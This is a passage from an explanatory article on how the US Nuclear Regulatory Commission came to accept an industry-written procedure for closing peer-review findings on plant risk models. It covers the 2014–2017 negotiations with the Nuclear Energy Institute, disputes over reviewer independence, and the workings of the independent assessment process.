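# Regulatory reliance on industry-written procedures for closing audit findings

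## What it means to close an audit finding

An audit finding is a fault that an auditor, inspector or other reviewer records when a plant, process or document falls short of a stated requirement. Closing the finding means recording a decision that the fault has been resolved and no further action is needed. Nuclear regulators, hospital accreditors, bank supervisors and aviation authorities all use findings and closures, as do organisations that test AI systems, though less formally.

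A regulator can make every closure decision itself, but each one takes staff time. Often it lets others decide under a closure procedure, a set of written rules for who may close a finding, on what evidence and with what record. The regulator relies on someone else's decision when it uses that decision in place of its own full review. It accepts, or endorses, a procedure written by others when it states that the procedure is an adequate way to meet its expectations. In the best-documented case, in May 2017, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees US reactors, accepted a procedure for closing findings about the models that plants use to estimate accident risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, wrote the procedure.

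### The life of a finding

A finding starts with a requirement. Under one requirement for these risk models, an analyst may leave out a possible flood inside the plant because operators would stop it in time, but only after showing, among other things, that the control room would get an indication of the flood, that someone could isolate the source, and that they would do so with high reliability. *Seismic PRA Peer Review Findings* (Fong and Pfefferkorn, 2016), a set of NRC slides with examples simplified for illustration, describes a plant whose analysts left out one flood solely because operators would have enough time to act, without justifying that time. The reviewers recorded this as a finding.

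To correct the problem, the plant proposed to describe the operators' actions in more detail, estimate the chance that they would fail, and put the flood back into the model. It said it expected the effect on the results to be minimal. Fong and Pfefferkorn objected to that claim because the plant gave no reason for it.

A proposal like this does not yet close the finding. Someone has to check whether the changed model now meets the original requirement. Then someone with the authority to close the finding decides whether to do so and records the reasons. In the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Expectations for an Industry Facts and Observations* (2017), agency staff treat a finding as closed only when no work remains on it, including paperwork. They also want the record, which is all that a reader outside the review has to go on, to explain how the plant addressed the fault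 and why the model now meets the requirement.

Corrections often fix a related problem instead of the fault itself. In another of the slides' examples, the reviewers could find no source for an error factor, a number that expresses how uncertain an estimate is. The plant classed the problem as "documentation only" and promised to add the figures and a brief discussion. But missing documentation sometimes means that nobody did the analysis, and Fong and Pfefferkorn also wanted a justification of the figures.

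Some findings are closed without any repair. One team of reviewers wanted evidence that a plant's analysts had checked a sample of the less important accident combinations in their model. The plant answered that the analysts had done this several times while building the model, and that the requirement was to make the check, not to document it. Fong and Pfefferkorn thought the plant's reasoning was sound. Closing a finding can therefore also mean judging that the reviewers asked for too much, so it matters a good deal who makes that judgement.

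### Who writes the rules, who applies them, who checks

The complaint that an industry "closes its own findings" can mean that the industry wrote the closure procedure, that its people apply the procedure to particular findings, or that the regulator has stopped checking the results. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a regulator can write strict rules and let each company apply them to itself, or a trade body can write rules that have outsiders decide while the regulator observes. So you can't judge how independent the decisions are just by knowing that the industry wrote the procedure.

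In the nuclear case, NEI wrote the procedure, and reviewers who did not work on the model apply it. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200, 2020), the agency may observe a closure review or audit its report. Before 2017, each licensee (the company that holds a plant's licence) resolved findings under its own procedures, and the NRC looked at the results one application at a time.

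A finding can be wrongly left open or wrongly closed, and the two mistakes affect different people. An open finding can make more work for the company. Fong and Pfefferkorn explain that if NRC staff cannot tell from the paperwork that a model meets a requirement, they generally have to send a request for additional information, a formal written question that the company must answer before the review can finish. A wrongly closed finding doesn't burden the company at first. Closed findings come off the list that the regulator reads. This is intentional, because the NRC staff who set out the 2017 expectations wanted to stop reviewing resolutions in depth and concentrate on key assumptions and on the areas that reviewers had marked as a concern. A fault closed by mistake falls outside both. The company therefore has a steady reason to want findings closed, while the harm from closing one too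 early may not show until somebody relies on the model for a decision it cannot support.

### The risk model

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of a plant that estimates how often accidents such as core damage would occur. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts first name the outcome they want to avoid, which for a power reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling water pipe, and estimate how often each will happen. An event tree then traces how the plant could respond, depending on whether safety systems work and how well operators act. For each system on the tree, a fault tree shows which combinations of broken parts would disable it.

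Every path through the event tree is an accident sequence. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the path. Adding up the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, which the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* calls the first measure of risk. A Level 1 PRA stops there. Level 2 also estimates releases of radioactivity, and Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries and contaminated land, with more uncertainty at each step.

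A made-up example shows why small modelling faults matter. Suppose a pipe breaks once in a thousand years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses cooling this way once in ten million years. If a shared defect also stops both pumps together one time in a thousand, the plant loses cooling roughly once in a million years. An analyst who forgot the shared defect would therefore underestimate the frequency by a factor of about ten. Leaving out the flood also makes the total too low, as does leaving out any other sequence.

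US plants run under rules that mostly prescribe engineering margins and layers of backup. A plant that wants relief from one of these rules can use its PRA to argue that the change would add little risk, and the NRC weighs the result alongside conventional engineering arguments. This is voluntary for operating reactors. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* notes that a request to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer may need only part of the PRA, while a programme that sorts all of a plant's equipment by safety significance may need all of it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2017), this sorting makes quality assurance and maintenance less burdensome for the parts that matter least. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that the licensing rule for advanced reactors which the NRC affirmed in March 2026 makes PRA central to safety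 classification and emergency planning, whereas the older rules treat it largely as a supplement.

### How a peer-review finding arises

Since the company's own model supports the company's own request, the NRC needs some reason to trust the model. It relies on a published standard and a peer review, in which a team of specialists compares the model with the standard, rather than examining each model in detail itself. Two professional bodies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), write the standard jointly. ASME (2024) describes a committee with a balance of interests and a period for public comment. NEI writes the manual for conducting the reviews as a trade body. *Availability of NEI 20-09* (Anderson, 2020) submits one such manual "on behalf of its members" and asks the NRC to endorse it.

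The standard has two tiers of technical requirements. Each high-level requirement states the general aim of one part of the model. The numbered, specific supporting requirements under it together define the minimum a modeller must do to meet it. Reviewers write their findings against the supporting requirements, which include the rule about leaving out floods.

The standard also grades many supporting requirements by capability category, which reflects how detailed and realistic the model is and how far it uses the plant's own data instead of generic data. Category I is the minimum. Category II corresponds to current good practice, and the NRC expects it to be enough for most applications, though a few call for some requirements at Category III. Fong and Pfefferkorn's slides describe a case in which reviewers found no evidence that analysts had searched the plant's operating history for minor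 events that hint at new ways for an accident to start. The reviewers rated the model at Category I for that requirement, because Category I does not require the search. The model met the minimum, but the plant had to resolve the finding before it could claim Category II.

The NRC counts a requirement as met if most of the model complies and the exceptions look like isolated oversights. The company must still fix those exceptions or show that they do not matter to the application, and document what it did.

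The reviewers are mostly people who build such models elsewhere in the industry. Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, they should have done the kind of work they are reviewing, and they should not review anything that they or their direct supervisor produced. They visit the site, walk through the plant where its layout matters, and write up each problem as a "fact and observation" (F and O), labeled either a finding or, for lesser points, a suggestion. A full-scope review covers every applicable requirement in the relevant part of the standard, while a focused-scope review covers only some of them. Focused-scope reviews typically follow an upgrade, which is a change to the model large enough to need a new peer review.

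There is reason to doubt that different teams apply all this consistently. In *Execution of the subset of issues from the standard important to TSTF-505*, Anderson (2018) circulated a draft of NEI's manual with the NRC's comments in the margin. Responding to a passage that anticipated more consistent reviews over time, an NRC commenter wrote that if this was still only a hope after almost 20 years, perhaps the reviewers were "doing something fundamentally wrong".

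### Findings that would not go away

The ASME/ANS standard requires a company to have its model peer reviewed, but not to close the resulting findings before using the model. Until 2017, there was also no explicit guidance on how to close them. In a working paper that includes comments from agency staff and industry, the NRC (2014) attributed the trouble with closing findings to this gap. Guidance at the time covered only how to use a peer review to support an application.

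A plant resolved findings under its own procedures, but in each new application it still had to list every finding from its latest peer review, describe what it had done, and add further justification or calculations for any it had not fully resolved. NRC staff read the list each time and often sent questions. The working group called the requirement an administrative burden of "minimal benefit to the licensee".

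The NRC also complained that applications typically held only summaries of the findings and repairs, sometimes with too little detail for staff to judge whether a repair addressed the concern. Where a plant had gone through several reviews of different versions of its model, it was hard to tell which findings still applied. The findings a plant had to discuss also depended on its request. A plant asking for more time between leak tests of its containment building had to discuss only those that left it short of Category I. Most other requests required discussing everything short of Category II, and for certain applications the NRC asked about all relevant findings.

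An industry commenter and the NRC had a minor disagreement over the label "documentation only." The commenter pointed out that reviewers who lack the documents to assess a technical requirement have to write the finding against that requirement, so a documentation finding should concern only documentation. The NRC agreed about the reviewers, but its staff objected that plants answered findings on technical requirements with just "documentation only" and didn't explain how they knew that nothing else was wrong.

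The only accepted way to close an old finding was to hold another peer review. Reviews are expensive, and few people were qualified to do them, especially for fires and earthquakes, with experienced staff retiring about as fast as new ones learned the work. A new review also tended to produce new findings. In a few cases the original team had come back to check the repairs, or the NRC had settled findings informally while handling several requests from the same plant, but neither was routine.

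Plants also could not count on a future peer review to close their findings. Industry had suggested in the draft that most plants hold peer reviews fairly regularly, but the NRC disagreed. In its experience, new full-scope reviews were rare, and plants mostly held focused reviews after upgrades. A plant that kept its existing methods could make many other changes without triggering a review, so it had no natural occasion to close findings. NRC staff mentioned that, in rare cases, plants were still reporting findings from full-scope reviews, graded "A" and "B" under an older scheme, as open and not adequately addressed. The working group wanted an additional way to close findings that was cheaper than a new peer review and robust enough that the NRC would not need to examine the underlying model in depth.

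## How a regulator came to accept an industry procedure

When the NRC accepted the closure procedure in 2017, it had relied on industry peer reviewers for more than a decade. Sunil Weerakkody, a senior adviser on risk assessment at the agency, traced that choice to 1999 in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2020), the transcript of a February 2020 meeting. In 1999, NRC staff were proposing the rule that lets plants sort their equipment by safety significance. They warned the Commission, the appointed members who head the agency, that the rule depended on sound risk models. Staff could either review and approve every model in full detail, or rely on independent peer reviewers and examine only the areas they thought important to safety.

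Nils Diaz, then the agency's chairman, wrote to the other commissioners in 2003 that this was a policy question for every use of risk models, not just for the one rule. They agreed, and the Commission later approved a staff plan built on peer review. Weerakkody added in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2020), the transcript of a follow-up meeting in November, that the industry also supported the choice. The final rule, which the NRC published in November 2004, refers to peer review.

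The Commission had decided who would look for faults in the models, but not who would determine whether a company had fixed them.

### Five candidates

The NRC and the industry had each set up a steering committee to promote the use of risk models in regulation. In 2014, a working group began considering how to close audit findings. In its working paper that October, the NRC group compared five options.

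The most direct option was to go back to the team that raised the finding. The group expected this to be quicker and cheaper than a fresh review because the team's members already knew the model and what worried them about it, and would only need to look at the repairs. But some reviewers might no longer be available, and the group thought that repeatedly reassembling even part of a team, especially its leader, could quickly become prohibitive. Because the team would judge only the repairs, not the whole model against the latest edition of the standard, a company whose original review used an older edition would still have to compare the two editions and deal with the differences, in what the industry calls a gap assessment.

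A new peer review avoids both problems. If it covers one technical element of the model, the new team's findings replace the old ones on that element. The draft raised the possibility of doing this on a schedule, perhaps every 10 or 15 years, to keep models up to date. But a new team has to work out from the paperwork what the first team meant, and some of that knowledge may be lost. New peer reviews were also the costly route that the working group was trying to move away from.

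The NRC could review and decide on a company's repairs itself, outside any particular application. This offered the most certainty, because the agency would have little reason to reopen its own decision, although staff couldn't rule that out for unforeseen uses of the model. Common requests could then go through a streamlined process without a detailed look at the model. But this approach would take a lot of work up front on both sides. The group compared it to reviewing an application, with rounds of written questions, and expected it to take much longer than the other approaches, which it thought would take two months or less. Only companies planning several applications would benefit much.

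The cheapest option was to let the licensee close its own findings, using staff or contractors who were independent of the original work. The licensee would keep the records for the NRC to audit and for future peer reviewers to read. Since the NRC would not necessarily see the findings, the group expected it to ask questions or audit the records, which would reduce the savings.

The industry proposed a hybrid that would sort findings into types and match each type to one of the other four methods. This would focus independent reviewers' time on the findings where it matters most. However, someone would first have to write the sorting rules, and the group thought the NRC might need a monitoring programme for findings that companies closed without independent review. NRC staff commented that the details still needed work.

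The draft also included the objection that the first three options set a higher bar than a company has to meet when it resolves problems under its quality assurance programme for safety equipment. The NRC asked the group to delete this. The industry's point seems to have been that if a utility can be trusted to fix a safety pump and sign off on the repair, it is odd to require outside reviewers for a computer model. The NRC replied that it did not want to use a conventional licensing process as the benchmark for this one, since many parts of a risk model fall outside quality assurance programmes. That answer is a bit thin, because it explains why the comparison is awkward but not why a model needs stricter treatment.

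### Whether a colleague can be independent

The sharpest disagreement in the paper was over whether a licensee's own staff could close findings independently. The draft listed lack of independence as a drawback of closure by the licensee, because a company could decide purely on its own interpretation that it had dealt with a finding. Industry commenters objected in the margin that independence was possible if the criteria called for a reviewer from the utility who had not been involved in the work.

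The NRC kept the sentence but softened it to say that the process was not "fully" independent. Its staff accepted that a utility could set up internal barriers that gave a reviewer some independence, but they were concerned about companies that own several plants. These companies generally expect all their plants to use consistent methods, so a reviewer from a sister plant who rules on a repair may also be ruling on their own plant's model. For example, if a finding concerns how the company estimates operator errors and the reviewer's plant uses the same method, rejecting it would also call that plant's model into question. The staff thought this bias could favour either accepting or rejecting a repair, and added that the company's organisation and ownership could affect most internal reviewers.

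Asking whether the reviewer has a stake in the answer is a stronger test of independence than asking whether the reviewer worked on the model. Outside contractors can fail this test too, since a consulting firm that sells the same method to many plants has a reason to defend it. The argument in the margin did not extend to contractors, but NRC staff later raised a related question when one contractor supplied most of the people on both sides of a closure review (Rosenberg, 2018, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report on Observations of Implementation*).

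NRC staff were willing to explore closure by the licensee, and they liked an industry suggestion from that month that utilities could exchange experts and close one another's findings. But they noted that if companies stopped sending findings in, some applications might no longer go to the NRC's risk specialists. Inspectors might then have to check the quality of the models, and they would depend heavily on good records of why each finding was closed. The staff also warned that the NRC's steering committee might have concerns.

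### An agreement, then a different draft

In June 2015, NEI published an industry white paper that reviewed the five options and recommended the hybrid. The NRC agreed in a letter of 7 January 2016.

One month later, NEI sent the NRC a draft appendix to its peer-review manuals, later known as Appendix X. The draft procedure was not a hybrid. A team of outside reviewers, the independent assessment team, would decide whether the company had resolved its findings. In the cover letter, *Industry Documents Supporting Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Technical Adequacy Process Improvements*, Anderson (2016) presented the draft as an important step toward carrying out the working group's recommendations, but did not mention that the industry had dropped the option it had recommended.

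The letter gives no reason for the switch, but a likely one is that the hybrid required the two sides to agree on which findings were minor enough for a company to close alone. That would have reopened the argument about colleagues. Independent assessment avoids the problem by sending every finding to outsiders. It also combines the advantages of two other options. The assessors look only at the repairs, as the original team would, and they can be anyone with the right qualifications, as on a new peer-review team.

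The NRC responded by drafting its own position. On 9 June 2016 NEI complained that the draft went against the working groups' consensus and would not make reviews more efficient. Joseph Giitter, who directed the NRC's risk assessment division, replied on 28 July in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response Concerning Industry Comments* (2016). He wrote that NEI had "incorrectly characterized" the efforts of both sides. The consensus had been about the hybrid, he argued, and it no longer applied because NEI had abandoned the hybrid without discussing it with the working group.

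Giitter's account of the history seems more accurate, because the dates fit it. NEI also complained about efficiency, and Giitter's July reply did not really answer that. It put off detailed comments until a joint meeting in October or November. In the meantime, the staff would keep working on independent assessment and observe the industry's pilot reviews, so that both sides could revise their documents based on what happened.

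The same letters record a second dispute. Along with the closure procedure, NEI had sent a proposal for a vetting panel that would review new modelling methods or direct others to review them. NEI complained that the NRC wanted to repeat the review after the panel had finished. Giitter pointed out that, under NEI's own document, NRC staff would review the panel's results and accept or reject them. So in 2016 the NRC was prepared to let outsiders judge whether a company had repaired a model properly, but it wanted to make the final decision on whether a new method was acceptable.

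### What the NRC agreed to in May 2017

NEI submitted the finished Appendix X on 21 February 2017. In a memorandum dated 13 April, NRC staff set out their expectations for an independent assessment, covering its process, scope, team qualifications and records. The memorandum was to serve as the basis for endorsing NEI's guidance. Although the final criteria came seven weeks after the procedure they would be used to judge, a draft NRC position had been available since at least June 2016, and NEI had commented on it in detail. The NRC and NEI thus developed the criteria and the procedure together.

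The NRC accepted the procedure by letter on 3 May 2017, "with limitations and clarifications". According to Rosenberg, the agency wrote that a licensee "should adhere to the guidance in Appendix X in its entirety" for the NRC to treat findings as closed and not require them in future applications. The agency added that it might continue to observe closure reviews and might audit them when considering a licensing request.

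Together with the April expectations, this gives a company three possible positions:

- If it follows the accepted procedure in full, it leaves the closed findings out of its applications. It still has to discuss any open findings on the parts of the model that the application uses, and explain how they affect the results.
- If it uses a different procedure, it has to show that this is consistent with the one the NRC accepted.
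- If it holds no independent assessment, it is back where it was before 2017 and must discuss how it resolved every finding on the relevant parts of the model.

Before 2017, companies described every finding to the NRC in each application, including findings they had closed. The staff no longer see closed findings automatically, but they can still decide to examine them. Companies keep a description of how they resolved each finding, with a reference to the closure team's final report, for auditors to read.

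A company must follow the procedure "in its entirety" to get the full benefit. It cannot adopt the convenient parts, such as the narrow scope, and skip the inconvenient ones, such as the rules on who may sit on the team. If it leaves something out, it has to argue its case with the NRC staff, which is the work the procedure was meant to save. The prospect of that extra work was enough to discourage omissions, so the NRC didn't need a penalty.

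Hardly anyone outside the industry and the agency took part in the negotiation. In September 2017 the two sides held a public meeting to exchange feedback on the first closure reviews, and neither objected to what the other presented. Miller (2017), in *Summary of September 29, 2017, Public Meeting with Nuclear Energy Institute*, records that nobody else asked a question or commented during the meeting. Afterwards a member of the public who had attended left a voicemail saying they felt the process was not rigorous. The summary gives no reasons for that view, so it cannot be assessed, but it is one of the few recorded reactions from someone outside the negotiation.

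### What acceptance obliges anyone to do

The NRC staff's acceptance of the procedure places very little legal obligation on plants. The staff planned from the start to move it into the next edition of Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's guide on when a risk model is good enough to use. Regulatory guides describe methods that the staff consider acceptable, but companies do not have to comply with them. The staff will accept a different method if it provides a sufficient basis for granting or continuing a licence. The guide repeats words like "requirement" from the industry standard, but the staff explain that they do not mean to create a legal duty by using them.

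In its notice announcing the 2020 edition, the NRC added that issuing the guide was not backfitting, which means imposing a new position on someone who already holds a licence or approval. (The same notice classes the guide as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so a document can be a rule for one purpose and entirely optional for another.)

In practice, companies have a strong incentive to follow the guide, because doing so spares them an in-depth review of their models by NRC staff. A company that takes another approach has to persuade the staff from scratch, and few would do that without a strong reason. The guide still allows the staff to review a model in depth for a new reactor design, where parts of the guide may not fit, or when a request is novel or its circumstances are unusual.

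Voluntary guidance sometimes feeds into a binding duty. US regulations require a company with a combined licence, which covers both building and operating a new reactor, to have a risk model before it loads fuel. The model must cover every type of initiating event and every operating mode for which an NRC-endorsed consensus standard exists a year before the planned loading date. The company must upgrade the model every four years, and each upgrade must reflect newly endorsed standards. When the NRC endorses another such standard, these companies' legal duties can therefore grow, even though the guide containing the endorsement is not binding. This applies to standards from bodies such as ASME and ANS, but not to NEI's closure procedure.

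Licence conditions can do the same for a single plant, and the NRC used them when it ran into trouble with new methods.

### From repairs to new methods

The problem began with fire risk models. Weerakkody told the advisory committee in November 2020 that about half of US licensees built them when they adopted a risk-informed alternative to the older fire protection rules. Much of this work was new, and analysts had to invent methods. The industry standard didn't define such methods or set requirements for judging them, so peer reviewers had no criteria for assessing them.

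NRC staff decided that a number of the fire methods lacked proper support and began to review the methods themselves. Some licensees thought the staff were redoing work that the Commission had handed to peer reviewers years before. At the February meeting, Weerakkody said the dispute had created "a lot of negative energy" and some loss of trust in the peer-review process. Each side had a point, because the peer reviews had followed the agreed process but that process had a gap.

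The gap became more serious when plants started asking for risk-informed completion times. Under this programme, a plant uses its risk model to work out how long it may keep a piece of equipment out of service, without going back to the NRC each time. The agency considers this one of the uses that depend most on the model. As a stopgap, the staff wrote a condition into the first several licences requiring the plant to get NRC approval before using a method outside the approved boundaries. Because a licence condition is legally binding, this addressed most of the safety concern, but it took a lot of staff time.

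Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, which the NRC issued in December 2020, replaced that arrangement with peer review. An association of companies that run pressurised water reactors, the most common type in the US, wrote six high-level and 21 supporting requirements for judging a newly developed method, and the NRC endorsed them. The NRC also endorsed all of NEI 17-07, a manual that NEI had compiled from its earlier peer-review manuals and Appendix X, as a way to meet the peer-review requirements of the ASME/ANS standard. The staff had raised about 72 comments in early meetings on the manual, and Weerakkody said they had resolved all of them with the industry. The staff had no exceptions left to attach to the manual, whereas they endorsed the standard itself with several pages of caveats.

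So outside reviewers can now approve something that the NRC had insisted on deciding for itself in 2016, but the agency also tightened one rule. Weerakkody stressed to the committee that closing a finding is very different from "dispositioning" it. A company dispositions a finding when it explains, for example, why the fault does not matter for one particular application. The finding stays open, and the explanation may not hold for the next application. Dispositioning is enough for most findings, but a company must close findings on a newly developed method, through the NRC or an independent review, before it uses the method in its model. The only alternative is for the method's developer to get the NRC to approve the method directly. The staff reasoned that a faulty method could have a large effect on the results.

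The guide also treats using a newly developed method as an upgrade, and an upgraded model needs a peer review before the company uses it to support an application.

### What the advisers asked

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of outside experts that Congress set up to advise the NRC. Its members speak only for themselves in meetings, but several had spent their careers on risk models, and their questions were better than most of the public comments. Only NEI, one individual, and the owners' association that had written the new requirements commented on the draft guide.

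Early in the February meeting, Dennis Bley told the NRC staff that the requirements for new methods read like a "tautology". He thought a lot of them dealt with deciding whether a method was new, and the rest described what any good analyst would do anyway. Mike Franovich, then speaking for the staff, agreed that the requirements were mostly about process, but argued that the right people following a sound process would give the agency enough confidence in the result. Weerakkody thought the criteria were detailed enough to make it very unlikely that a bad method would get through, but still described that outcome as a hope.

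Bley's criticism applies to more than the 2020 guide. A regulator that accepts a procedure is mostly accepting rules about who decides and how they record the decision. Those rules can keep out unqualified or conflicted reviewers, but they can't supply technical judgement. If nobody in the field knows yet whether a method works, even a well-run review can't settle the question. The NRC's answer is, in effect, that its own staff would be in the same position and would take longer.

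Weerakkody also said in February that the staff were asking the agency's lawyers whether moving this responsibility to independent reviewers raised legal concerns. The transcript does not include the lawyers' view. The NRC issued the guide ten months later, so the lawyers evidently saw no reason to stop it.

In November the committee asked more practical questions. Vesna Dimitrijevic, who led the session, asked whether a plant that already runs an approved programme, such as one that uses the risk model to choose which pipes to inspect, needs a peer review as soon as it upgrades the model. Shilp Vasavada of the NRC staff said no, because the plant can keep using the old model for that programme until reviewers have checked the new one. Dimitrijevic then asked what happens if the new model gives significantly different results. Weerakkody answered that licence conditions require a company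 to make sure that changes it has already made to the plant remain acceptable, but no rule requires a prompt peer review. "It may not be the perfect answer," Weerakkody conceded. A company could therefore have a better model and still make decisions with the older one for some time, and the company decides when to hold the review.

The most heated exchange was about a new appendix to the draft guide, which listed hazards that a risk model should consider. Commenters pointed out that the list went further than the 2009 standard that the guide endorsed, so the staff cut some hazards to match the standard, including the dropping of a heavy load inside the plant. Bley objected that analysts had studied heavy load drops for decades and found them significant in some cases, and that a shorter list made it more likely that someone would miss something. José March-Leuba added that a model that leaves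 out hazards can only give a lower bound on the risk.

Anders Gilbertson, the guide's technical lead, replied that the staff did not want to expand their endorsement of the standard indirectly, that the standard's own list was not mandatory, and that they would reconsider the missing hazards for Revision 4. Bley was understandably not satisfied. The NRC knew about a hazard and removed it from its own guidance to match a document written by someone else. Endorsing an outside standard saves a regulator from writing one, but it also creates pressure to leave out anything the standard doesn't include.

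### Since 2020

The NRC does not appear to have replaced Revision 3 or changed its policy on closing findings in 2025 or 2026, but pressure for change has grown. NEI's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) repeats the institute's call, now more than a decade old, for significant reform of the agency. It cites the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024, and President Trump's May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC. Risk models also matter more under the advanced-reactor rule of March 2026, although Regulatory Guide 1.200 covers only light-water reactors, the conventional type.

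If the NRC has fewer staff hours for each application, it will have more reason to rely on closure reviews and less capacity to check them. Meanwhile, the organisation that writes the closure procedure is campaigning to change the NRC, which accepts it. That is ordinary trade association work and doesn't make the procedure any worse, but it means the negotiation of 2014 to 2017, when NRC staff had time to argue over single sentences in the margin, may not be a good guide to the next one.

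### The conditions for acceptance

The NRC never published a general list of conditions for relying on an industry closure procedure, so they have to be inferred from what it did and did not insist on.

The NRC does not seem to have minded that NEI wrote the procedure, and its staff were willing to drop the hybrid they had agreed to a month before NEI replaced it. But they held firm on who decides whether a finding is closed. In 2014 they would not call a utility's uninvolved staff fully independent, and the procedure they accepted gives the decision to people who had no part in the work under review. It probably helped that these people judge repairs against a standard that two professional societies maintain, with the NRC's own exceptions, rather than one written by the industry.

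The staff observed the process in use before accepting it. They promised in July 2016 to observe the pilots, and they finished a memorandum on their observations on 1 May 2017, two days before the acceptance letter. They also kept the right to continue observing after acceptance. Companies had to follow the whole procedure to get the benefit, and the old staff review remained the fallback. This condition works only because the old review was slow and companies wanted to avoid it. A regulator that did not already review findings closely could not have offered the same incentive.

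The NRC extended its reliance to new methods only after there were written requirements for reviewers to apply. Experience with fire models had shown the problems that arise without such requirements.

The staff expectations of April 2017 cover the process, the team and the records in detail, but they set no target for accuracy. Nobody had to show how often an independent assessment team closes a finding that it should have left open, or how that compares with the NRC's own reviewers. The agency accepted the procedure because it was satisfied with how the reviews worked and with the people doing them, and it would have to find out afterwards, by watching, whether the closures were right.

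## How the industry closure review works

NEI incorporated Appendix X into its combined manual, NEI 17-07. In the December 2018 draft that Anderson sent to the NRC, the procedure is five pages long. Most of its instructions use the word "should", and it takes its definitions of "independent" and "upgrade" from the ASME/ANS standard. The NRC staff's April 2017 expectations supply some of the detail that NEI left out, so readers need both documents to understand how a closure review should work.

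A closure review covers only some of what peer reviewers write down. On the draft's sample form, reviewers can propose a way to resolve each observation. They mark an observation as a suggestion, not a finding, if the company can deal with it when time permits or decide not to. The label the original reviewers choose therefore largely determines whether an outsider will ever check the repair.

### Three ways to close a finding

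A company that has repaired its model can close the findings through a new peer review, through the NRC, or through an independent assessment.

In a new peer review, the team reads the old findings for information but does not have to check each repair. Its own findings then replace the old ones within the review's scope. NEI reasons that the old findings no longer matter because the new team has just compared the current model with the standard.

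This works only if the new team looks at every requirement in its scope. If it skips one, an old finding against that requirement is dropped without anyone having checked the repair. The NRC's margin comments on the draft do not address the closure appendix, presumably because the agency had already accepted that text, but several concern whether reviewers must examine every requirement. One commenter objected that numerous passages wrongly implied that reviewers could skip some supporting requirements. Another did not understand a passage about examining some parts of a model more deeply than others, and thought it conflicted with the understanding that reviewers look reasonably at all requirements.

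The draft now calls for a full-scope team to either review each requirement or document why it does not apply. But when an NRC staff member raised the issue again on a call, Anderson replied that the wording was quoted directly from the standard, which NEI could not edit. The standard did let reviewers leave some aspects of a model unassessed, provided they saw enough to agree on each technical element. NEI's companion manual for advanced reactors, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), quotes a newer standard under which reviewers must address every supporting requirement in the scope of the review.

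Anderson (2019), in *NEI-17-07 and revision to PWROG document on review requirements\definitions*, sent the NRC a near-final version of NEI 17-07 with a list of a few NRC comments that NEI had not incorporated as written.

The NRC can also close findings itself. The 2018 draft covers this option in two sentences and leaves the process to a discussion between the company and the agency.

The rest of the procedure covers independent assessment, which resembles a small peer review. The team looks only at the findings the company asks it to close and does not write new ones.

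### What the company prepares

The company sends the assessment team a package at least two weeks before the site visit. It contains the exact wording of each finding, the supporting requirements the finding concerns, the original reviewers' reasons for rating those requirements as unmet, and the company's explanation of how it resolved the problem.

The exact wording of a finding matters because a company that paraphrases it can narrow it, perhaps without meaning to. The list of requirements also has to include indirect ones. For example, some requirements for fire models refer back to requirements for the basic model of equipment failures. If reviewers wrote a finding against one of these fire requirements, the company has to list both that requirement and the one it refers to, so that the team judges the repair against both.

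For each finding, the company also states in writing whether its repair is maintenance, an upgrade or something else, and justifies the answer.

### Maintenance or upgrade

An assessment team cannot close a finding if the repair is an upgrade that no peer review has covered. Under the NRC's 2020 guide, maintenance is any change that is not an upgrade, and a change is an upgrade if it does at least one of the following:

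- It brings in a method that the plant's peer-reviewed model did not use before.
- It applies a method from that model in a different context.
- It makes supporting requirements apply that did not apply before, as when a company adds a model of a new hazard.

The NRC reasons that a company has already shown it can apply the methods in a peer-reviewed model, but has not yet shown this for an upgrade. The size of a change's effect on the results does not determine whether it is maintenance or an upgrade. Correcting a badly wrong pump failure rate could double the calculated core damage frequency and still be maintenance, while adopting a different method for estimating operator errors would be an upgrade even if the total hardly changed.

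"A different context" is probably the hardest of these tests to apply. The guide's glossary does not define the phrase, although the NRC endorses separate guidance from the pressurised-water owners' group as one way to sort changes. If analysts use a method for pumps and then apply it to valves, one reviewer could reasonably call that a new context and another could call it routine.

Newly developed methods are the extreme case, and their definition has changed. In 2017, NRC staff treated a method as new if they had not reviewed it. They could accept a method explicitly, in a published document, or implicitly, when several applications had used it and the staff had no record of rejecting it. Under the 2020 guide, a method is newly developed if someone devised it separately from current practice or fundamentally changed an existing method. Current practice means methods that the industry widely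 uses, that public analyses have shown to be sound, and that the NRC accepts. The later definition is better, because under the earlier one a method could stop being new simply because nobody at the agency had objected to it.

An assessment team that comes across such a method doesn't judge it, and leaves the related findings open unless the company has arranged a peer review of the method. NEI added in its 2020 manual that only the owner or developer of a method can use the closure process for findings on the method itself.

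A company has an incentive to classify a repair as maintenance, because an upgrade means paying for another peer review. The main protection is that the assessment team checks the company's classification and gives the basis for its own in the final report. The company can also arrange in advance for the same team to carry out a focused-scope peer review during the visit. The team can write new findings in that review. The review may also cover more than the repair, because the NRC expects it to include all applicable supporting requirements under any high-level requirement that drew a finding in the earlier review.

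### Who sits on the team

NEI's text calls for two qualified reviewers for each finding, a lead and a supporting reviewer, but allows one reviewer for a finding "related to a single SR" (supporting requirement). Taken literally, this exception could cover most findings, since the sample form has space for only one supporting requirement. NEI probably meant it for assessments that cover only one requirement in total, because it describes the exception as matching its rules for peer reviews.

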